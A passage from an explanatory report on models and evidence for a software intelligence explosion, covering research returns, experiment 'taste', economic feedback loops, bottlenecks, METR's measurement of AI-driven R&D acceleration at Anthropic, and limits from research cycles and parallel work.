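| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The lowest figure, from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is especially relevant to fixed hardware. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from innovations whose benefits depend on how much computing power developers use, so some of it would not have happened if companies had stopped buying chips. Leaving out the lowest figure would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

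The measure of effort matters just as much. If research effort includes computing power for experiments, it grows by 1.15 a year on the logarithmic scale instead of 0.86, and r falls to 0.8. If it includes research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number grows by only about 23% a year, r is above 4.

#### Capability: 3.45

There is no complete public list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share indirectly. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In METR's data from January 2026, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to computing power.

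He then estimates how much work consists of long tasks, using 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold.

The estimate for long tasks is based on little data, because only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours and none took more than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would cut the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still higher than the efficiency returns.

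#### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. The capability and efficiency returns were both above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80% of the draws.

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. He meant them to span the published evidence, but that doesn't establish how likely each value is. The result is particularly sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The inputs also describe past AI development, partly over different periods. The data on running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022.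 Tadepalli says that such noisy data cannot support a precise probability, even if the model is right.

His central estimate is also very close to the threshold. Lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model, no matter how fast capability improved.

His model resolves only part of his own objection. Within each task, many poor attempts can still replace one excellent one. If AI becomes better than any human at choosing research directions, that appears in the model only as an increase in efficiency. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. Because some tasks are always left to people, it does not describe fully automated research.

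### How well AI systems choose experiments

Machine researchers might make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing better ones. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill, which is part of what researchers call "taste". They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model described each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote the code in every run. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

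Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. The best models' efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since then.

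With a fixed stock of chips, doubling this efficiency has the same effect as doubling the time available for experiments. The ceiling that Whitfill and Wu describe would then keep rising without new hardware. There is also some direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, used experiments more efficiently when it spent more time reasoning. Having it keep thinking while experiments ran improved its efficiency by a further 38%, though this further gain could be due to chance.

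The models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency. Their scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Models' ability to improve on a good result has grown more slowly than their ability to reach one quickly. A software intelligence explosion needs continuing improvement, so the slower trend may be as relevant as the faster one.

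The models also did not invent new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. None contained a component absent from the existing literature. Most of the better solutions combined known techniques. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to develop a new method.

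Most research also lacks the clear scores that these problems provided. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. In the tests, experiments ran one after another on a single chip, whereas leading AI companies run much larger experiments in parallel.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend in taste into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The probability that improving taste alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on their small problems. The AI models they tested also came from companies that kept increasing the computing power used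 for training, so taste might improve more slowly if that growth stopped.

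## Models in which output pays for more research

A company with fixed chips and staff cannot reinvest the money its better software earns. Real AI companies spend much of that money on more computing power. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek build this second loop into a model of the whole economy. In their model, machines improve software, hardware and other technology, the improvements raise output, and part of the output pays for more machines.

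### Why people do not close the loop

Countries already spend part of their output on research, and research raises output. This does not produce runaway growth, because the scarce input is people. If output doubles, a country can offer researchers twice as much money, but it has no more people to hire. It can move some people into research from other jobs, but only up to a point. In Kremer's model of early history, higher output led to a larger population, but it no longer does.

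Output can still buy machines. Each additional lathe or lorry adds less than the last, because the same workers have to operate all of them. A machine that does a researcher's job doesn't have this limit. The more tasks machines can do without people, the more closely the economy resembles the one in Kremer's model, except that output pays for more chips instead of more children.

### The condition for explosive growth

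In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)·β_A) > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that machines do in one part of the economy, and each β is the difficulty parameter for one kind of research:

- f_Y is the automated share of the work that produces ordinary goods and services.
- f_S and β_S refer to research on AI software.
- f_H and β_H refer to research on computer hardware.
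- f_A and β_A refer to research on all other technology.
- α is the elasticity of output with respect to ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles.

The duplication parameter, λ, is 1 here, so 1/β_S equals r for software. For other values of λ, each β stands for the ratio β/λ.

To see where the condition comes from, let N be the total work machines can do, which is the number of chips multiplied by hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Suppose society always spends the same share of its output on chips, and N rises by 1%.

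1. Machines do a share f_Y of ordinary work, so output eventually rises by f_Y percent. Purchases of chips rise by the same percentage.
2. Research effort on software rises by f_S percent. Because research gets harder, software efficiency eventually rises by f_S/β_S percent.
3. In the same way, hardware efficiency rises by f_H/β_H percent.
4. Other technology improves by f_A/β_A percent. This raises output by more than the same percentage, because some of the extra output goes into buildings and vehicles, which raise output again. The full effect is 1/(1 − α) times as large, and it too pays for chips.

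The four effects add up to a second rise in N. If the sum is above 1, each rise is larger than the last, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, each rise is smaller than the last, and growth continues only as long as something outside the loop, such as population, keeps growing.

When machines do all software research and no other research, f_S is 1 and both f_H and f_A are zero. The condition becomes f_Y + r > 1, or

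r > 1 − f_Y.

This is the condition r > 1 − s derived earlier for a budget that grows with the research community. The share f_Y serves as the investment response, s, because output, and therefore the budget, rises by f_Y percent when the machine workforce grows by 1%. Here s depends on how much of the economy machines have automated, whereas modellers who choose s directly are making an assumption about how people behave. If machines do 5% of ordinary work, s is 0.05, and r has to exceed 0.95.

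### How little automation the model needs

Davidson and colleagues find that growth can become explosive when machines do only 13%, 17% or 20% of the work, depending on where they do it. These thresholds follow if β is 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3 for other technology, and α is one third. A 1% increase in each kind of research effort then improves software by 1%, hardware by 5%, and other technology by a third of 1%, which raises output by half of 1%.

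| Where machines do an equal share of the work | Sum for full automation | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production and all research | 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 + 5 = 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |

Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total in the first row. The two terms that depend on economic output, for ordinary production and other technology, make up a fifth. Automating software research alone would bring the sum to at most 1, which is not quite enough.

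The low value of β for hardware comes from the history of Moore's law. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, while research effort had grown by about 7% a year, a ratio of 5. But a ratio of growth rates gave a badly wrong estimate for the chess program Stockfish, and chips may be closer to their physical limits now than in those decades. If β for hardware were 1, the threshold in the first row would rise from 13% to 29%.

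The thresholds also apply to shares of *all* tasks in a field, including operating laboratories and factories, so an AI that writes most of a chip designer's code may still do much less than 20% of hardware research.

### The six-year simulation

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues let machines do all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. The model reaches a singularity within six years. With the values used above, the condition adds up as follows:

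0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.025 = 1.325.

The first and last terms, which involve economic output, contribute only 0.075, so the sum would still be 1.25 without them. Hardware research accounts for about three quarters of the excess over 1. The sum would be less than 1 if r for software were below about 0.68, and published estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it.

A simpler calculation, which leaves out the effect of output, shows why the singularity comes so soon. Suppose that software efficiency triples in the first year and hardware improves by 35%, and that machines do all software research and 5% of hardware research. If the number of chips never changes, the singularity comes after 7.9 years. If the number instead grows about 2.5-fold every year, roughly matching the recent growth in total computing capacity, the singularity comes after 3.3 years.

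The second case is faster because, with β at 1 and all software research automated, the growth rate of software is proportional to total hardware capacity. Spending that rises on a fixed trend, regardless of what the machines achieve, therefore brings the date forward by more than four years. But without automated hardware research, this spending alone would produce double-exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's model, rather than a singularity.

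### The bottleneck objection

All these results assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which means that more machine work can always make up for scarce human work. If machines do 20% of research tasks, a 1% increase in machine work raises research effort by 0.2%, whatever the ratio of machine to human work. Enough computing power devoted to a fifth of the tasks could then produce any amount of research, even if people did the other four fifths no faster than today.

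Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who devised the idea production function) rejects this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, as in Tadepalli's, slow research tasks hold up the rest, and a parameter θ measures how much. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 at θ = 0 and 0.5 at θ = −1. When θ = −1, the overall pace is a harmonic mean of the pace at each task, so the slowest tasks count most.

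About two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries goes on people, which leaves at most a third for machines. The next table applies Jones's formula to that share to show how much faster research becomes if machines improve at the tasks they already do but take over no new ones.

| Improvement in machines | Research speed-up, θ = 0 | Research speed-up, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
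| 10 times | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.25 |

With θ at −1, even infinitely capable machines would make research less than three times as fast. The limit is lower if some of the machines are equipment that AI does not replace, such as microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the non-human work, the limit is 1.44 times the original speed.

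Jones's evidence for θ comes from his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of research teams in hundreds of fields, in which the typical estimate was about −1. The study compared teams with different people, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is a good argument against θ being close to 1, but weaker evidence for any particular negative number, because nobody knows how fast economics would have advanced without computers.

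Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They fit a model with automated production and research to US history. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to "weak links", the tasks still done by humans, who improve slowly.

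Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones's formula can be used to see how fast that is. Let M be the factor by which machines have improved, and let h be the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do. If machines do half of all tasks at the start and θ is −1, the speed-up is

2.25/[h + (1 − h/2)/√M]².

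If machines improve a millionfold and people keep all their present tasks, research becomes about 2.2 times as fast. If people keep a quarter of those tasks, it becomes 36 times as fast, and if they keep one in a thousand, about 560,000 times as fast.

The long-run outcome depends on how quickly h falls as M rises. If each 1% improvement in machines removes u percent of the remaining human tasks, research effort eventually rises by 2u percent or by 1%, whichever is smaller. With u = 0.1, the long-run effect is the same as an automated share of 20% in the condition above. With u = 0.5 or more, the human tasks no longer limit the growth of research effort. If machines stop taking over tasks, u is zero and the explosion ends, no matter how good machines become at the tasks they already do.

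So the two sides disagree mainly about the last human tasks. Jones calculates that a tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over roughly half of today's human research tasks, and that automating 90% of them raises the limit on the speed-up to 225-fold. He thinks very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as mathematics and software design, but he expects much less in fields that depend on experiments.

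This objection matters for the low thresholds of 13% to 20%, because they depend mostly on hardware progress. Making a better chip requires factories, chemicals and test equipment, so the objection is strongest for hardware, where the model relies most on fast progress. Software research fits the model better, although its experiments also require computing power.

### Investment as a decision

Davidson and colleagues assume that society spends a constant share of its output on chips. Two other models let the share change. In Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), the share of world output going to AI rises on a schedule. It rises faster once AI is useful enough to attract wide attention, and stops rising at a ceiling. The investment response is therefore high for a while and then falls.

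GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, assumes a planner instead of such a schedule. Each year the planner chooses how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, to get the most benefit over time. Very fast expansion costs extra. Because the planner looks ahead, investment can jump before the machines have produced anything if the expected return is high enough. No fixed value of s can describe this, because spending depends on how the research community is expected to develop. The planner is better informed and better coordinated than real investors.

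### One company instead of an economy

The loop through output is still weak for most of the economy, but it may already be strong for an AI company, because better models bring in revenue that pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let "output" stand for either a country's production or one company's revenue. A single company can also buy many more chips without raising their price much, while an entire economy cannot.

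They then ask whether AI progress would accelerate if human staff and computing power stopped growing. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

1. *The returns to research, r.* Efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, so they set r to 1.
2. *The response of capability to efficiency.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Tripling the computing power used in training raises a model's score by about 7 points, and they assume that tripling efficiency does the same. As an elasticity, this is 6.5.
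3. *The response of research effort to capability.* This is the percentage by which each additional point on the index raises effective research effort. Nobody has measured it directly.

With the first two numbers fixed, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point.

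A 16-point gain is equivalent to making training about 12 times as efficient. If r is 1, AI would have had to multiply research effort by 12 to produce that gain by itself, but the engineers reported a fourfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, the feedback was 56% as strong as a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure also covers only engineers' work. If human work and computing power for experiments were equally important, making engineers four times as productive would only double research effort, and the return would be about 4% per point. They also warn that the return is likely rising, so an average since early 2025 could be well below the value for the newest models.

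Other data would give the opposite answer. The tripling of efficiency covers only the first stage of training, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold each year. If research effort is still tripling, r rises to 2.1 and the required return falls to about 7%, below the 9% they found. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the required return is higher.

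#### Adding the revenue

The comparison of 9% with 15% leaves out the loop through revenue, because Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower. Their full condition includes the loop, so one can estimate how much difference it could make.

The condition requires a total of 1, and the feedback through research supplies 0.56. If the rest has to come from money spent on computing power for training, better models would have to raise the company's budget about 2.9-fold over the same 16 points. If the money also buys computing power for research, and that computing power makes up half of research effort, the budget only has to double.

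Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the 16-point gain took more than a year. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the revenue loop is strong enough to sustain a feedback that would otherwise die out. The investment rule would then determine the outcome, as it did for a technology with r = 0.8 under different budgets.

There are good reasons not to take the revenue growth at face value. Some of it comes from new customers discovering products that already existed, so better models did not cause all of it. Research may also improve skills that matter for AI development, such as optimising code, without making the product much more useful to other people. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills *narrow* capabilities, and call those that make the product more widely useful *broad* capabilities. Revenue depends on broad capabilities,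 so faster progress in narrow ones alone would not pay for itself.

A company's budget also need not follow its revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors provide most of the money that AI companies spend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's registration to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. The company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but its commitments to buy computing power were about $800 billion, six times its cash. Anthropic was covering its current costs, but had planned its future computing power around revenue or investment it did not yet have.

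### The measured acceleration at Anthropic

Two months after Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided much more direct evidence about one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews.

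METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based this mainly on scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of competitors.

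The assessment is also relevant to how much of the acceleration came from spending. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

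This points to research productivity as the main cause, although an estimate of what is "due to AI" would also include any extra help that comes from higher spending. A company that spends far more on the chips that run AI assistants will get more help from them even if the models do not improve. The public evidence is not enough to separate the effect of better models from the effect of higher spending, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

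#### How much faster researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better software and through more training computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
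2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the increase in work has to be the square of the increase in progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. To maintain the pace for several months, researchers need a larger boost than at the start, perhaps 10 times.

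Anthropic staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times from internal models, which fits Cotra's figure. The second step is the least certain. Davidson and Houlden's median value for the effect of research work on progress is 0.3, lower than Cotra's 0.5. At 0.3, tripling the speed of software progress would take about 39 times as much work.

Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold boost in their calculation. If that self-report and the 12-fold one are both accurate, the boost tripled in a few months. If the newer models scored less than about seven points higher on the index, the return on each point would have been above the 15% threshold over that period. Informal reports from different groups of staff cannot establish this, but they do support the suggestion that the return has been rising.

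#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when two conditions hold. It must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

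In August 2026, Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report was less definite, and METR calculated from it that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

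In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share registration that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Would progress accelerate without new inputs? |
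|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gain in research effort per point of capability | About 9%, with 15% required | No, on average since early 2025 |
| METR | Recent pace of improvement compared with the earlier pace | About 2 times | Not measured |
| Anthropic's threshold | Whether AI has doubled the pace or is expected to | Met, on expectations | Not measured |

The first two results are consistent, although they look inconsistent. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through better research, to another that is half as large. The total improvement is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 times the first one. So if the feedback is half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires, the pace of progress eventually doubles, provided that human staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates. With a strength of 0.56, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the pace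 settles at about 2.3 times the old one.

If staff and computing power stopped growing, progress would fade under this weaker feedback but keep accelerating under a feedback stronger than 1. The two cases can look the same before the pace has doubled. A stronger feedback remains possible, since METR, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Better evidence would come from whether the pace keeps rising well beyond a doubling while Anthropic's staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

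## Limits from research cycles and from working in parallel

In the equations in the previous sections, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train, test and release a model before the model can help build its successor. The equations also have 1% more researchers always raising the rate of progress by λ percent, whether the field has a thousand researchers or a billion. Both assumptions make a singularity easier to reach.

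### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Even with immediate feedback, growth can keep accelerating and still be finite at every date. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the boundary between this kind of growth and a singularity. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for its computing power, and at first assumed that each unit of added knowledge multiplies computing power by a constant factor. If people do the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, so that dW/dt = V, computing power grows at a rate proportional to V² and becomes infinite at a finite date.

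Moravec admitted that the constant factor was too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He then tried weaker links between knowledge (W) and computing power (V). Knowledge grows exponentially if V is proportional to W, but he was surprised to find a singularity if V is proportional to W².

He arrived at W² by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. The second assumption is an investment rule, because the number of computers depends on how much people spend on them. With a fixed number of computers, growth in this model is only exponential, so the rising investment creates the singularity.

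Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined rules between these two. The table shows some of his solutions for a quantity x that starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

| Growth proportional to | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | None |
| x^1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 100 years |
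| x·(1 + ln x) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 595 | 10^64 | None |
| x·(1 + ln x)² | 2.7 | Infinite | – | – | 10 years |

The third rule, dx/dt = k·x·(1 + ln x), has no singularity. Substituting y = ln x gives dy/dt = k·(1 + y), so y grows exponentially and x = e^y grows double-exponentially. Squaring the factor 1 + ln x makes y grow hyperbolically, and the singularity returns. But x can grow more slowly for a long time under a rule with a singularity than under one without. After 50 years, x has grown about a thousandfold under the rule x^1.1 and by a factor of 10^64 under the third rule.

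Kurzweil discussed such equations with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge in 2003. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred x·log x to powers above 1 and thought that double-exponential growth was already visible in historical data. Kurzweil's objection to infinite knowledge doesn't explain why the equation should contain a logarithm, but Ord suggests a mechanism that would produce one. If x is the number of AI researchers, each researcher's productivity might rise with the logarithm of x because they benefit slightly from each other's work. Ord adds that duplicated work or increasing difficulty could easily upset this balance. Investment could upset it too, since spending that rose with any positive power of x would produce a singularity again.

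### How long each cycle takes

Ord's stronger reason to expect growth without a singularity concerns the *generation time*. He defines this as the time a gain takes to go once around the feedback loop, from better AI to better research to still better AI. Epidemiologists use the same term for the time between one infection and the infections it causes.

The smooth equations have no such delay. If AI capability, A, starts at 1 and rises by A² in each cycle, it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five cycles. A grows extremely fast but is finite after any number of cycles. With the corresponding smooth equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity by the end of the first cycle.

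Cycles can also get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles. Ord proves that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The cycle times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ..., add up to a finite total.
- The gains from the cycles add up without bound.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, A is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many cycles fit before then and each adds a finite amount. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never exceeds a fixed limit, even after infinitely many cycles.

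A singularity requires research cycles to shorten fast enough that their total time is finite. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each cycle multiplies A by an enormous factor. The total is finite if the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, and a gain of only 1/n per cycle is then enough for a singularity.

If the first cycle takes 2 years and each cycle doubles the speed of machine researchers, later cycles take 1 year, 6 months and so on. The total is four years, as in the "speed explosion" that Chalmers described. The next table compares this with a version in which every cycle takes at least three months.

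| Time from start | Speed, no minimum | Speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum, growth settles at a factor of 16 a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it is much faster than in the first cycle, when the machines' speed grew by only about 41% a year.

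A singularity can occur even if speed doesn't double in every cycle. Ord credits Moravec with the finding that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. The cycles then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

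Ord thinks research cycles very likely have some minimum length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this leaves the model unchanged, so he expects such improvements to run out quickly. He therefore considers it plausible that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the cycles, continue at a fast exponential rate once they reach their minimum length, and level off as AI approaches some upper limit.

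More investment can increase the gain from each cycle, but by Ord's theorem, this cannot produce a singularity if the cycle time has a minimum. Investment can also shorten cycles, for example by splitting a training run across more chips, but only until the remaining steps have to be done in sequence. Starting new projects before old ones finish does not remove the limit either, because, as Ord points out, even a smooth equation has no singularity if progress depends on capability a fixed time earlier.

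Spending decisions also follow a cycle, which limits growth. Suppose that efficiency never improves, that the budget is proportional to C^1.5, where C is the size of the community, and that the community initially grows by 10% a year. If funders adjust the budget continuously, the community becomes infinite after 20 years. If they set it once a year, based on the community's size at that time, the community never becomes infinite, though it reaches 53 times its original size after 20 years and about 5,900 times after 25.

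This makes a measured acceleration harder to interpret. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% don't necessarily lead to a singularity, though they might look like the approach to one. If they kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year but remain finite at every later date. Doubling times can fall towards zero even when cycle times stay the same, so Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their cycle times. He also warns that progress can be dangerously fast without a singularity. AI that made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

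### How many researchers can work at once

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likens gains in AI efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks how much of this growing population a field can use. Two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would, whereas a company that doubles everything in its factory can at least double its output.

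A λ below 1 allows for some of this waste, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can go. With λ = 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 8 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 63 times as fast. In this model, a large enough staff could therefore double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. Trammell considers this implausible. Engineers have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times, and with today's tools no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes.

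He therefore adds *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages teams of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can put to use.

Machine researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can share code and experimental records, and new copies don't need years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. After that, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual results still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, a slower explosion is still possible. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth,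 automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

A simple equation can illustrate these cases. With fixed computing power, the number of machine researchers is proportional to their efficiency, x. Suppose that the number who can usefully work at once is proportional to x^p. If p is below 1, this ceiling eventually limits research, and growth is hyperbolic only if

r > 1/p.

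The table uses r = 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, with λ = 1. Efficiency takes one month to double at first, and the ceiling applies from the start.

| p | Ten doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 0.9 | 8.2 months | 22 months |
| 0.83 | 10 months | None |
| 0.5 | 35 months | None |
| 0 | 34 years | None |

A slight limit on parallel work can remove the singularity while barely delaying the first thousandfold improvement. The delay would be even smaller if the ceiling started well above the number of machine researchers. If it started a thousand times higher, the first ten doublings would take about 6.3 months for any p in the table. Trammell's argument therefore changes long-run forecasts more reliably than forecasts for the first year. If r is below 1, there is no explosion on fixed inputs, with or without the ceiling.

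Once the ceiling applies, buying more chips to run more researchers doesn't speed up progress, so the investment response, s, drops out of the condition. In an earlier example, a technology with r = 0.8 reached a singularity because its budget grew in proportion to the research community. Under this ceiling, it would need p above 1.25, whatever the budget. Money can still help if it pays for faster chips or better coordination, but finding those improvements also takes research, which faces the same kind of limit.

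Nobody has measured p. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test that METR published in July 2026, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. For comparison, METR estimated from interviews that human contributors' work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

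This is weak evidence about parallel work. The results come from a single run, and the agents may have stopped because they had used up the easy ideas, which could happen even to one agent working alone. Trammell proposes fixing the time and varying the number of agents, which would help separate this explanation from a limit on parallel work.

AI could also speed up research without adding researchers if each researcher became more capable. Greater variety among AI researchers would help too, because copies of the same model tend to share biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

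### One company and a whole field

Researchers in different organisations can also learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with a *reproduction number*, like the one for an infectious disease. It compares how much a small gain in AI capability helps later research with how much harder the gain makes further progress. Each gain leads to a larger one if the number is above 1, and the effects of a gain fade if it is below 1.

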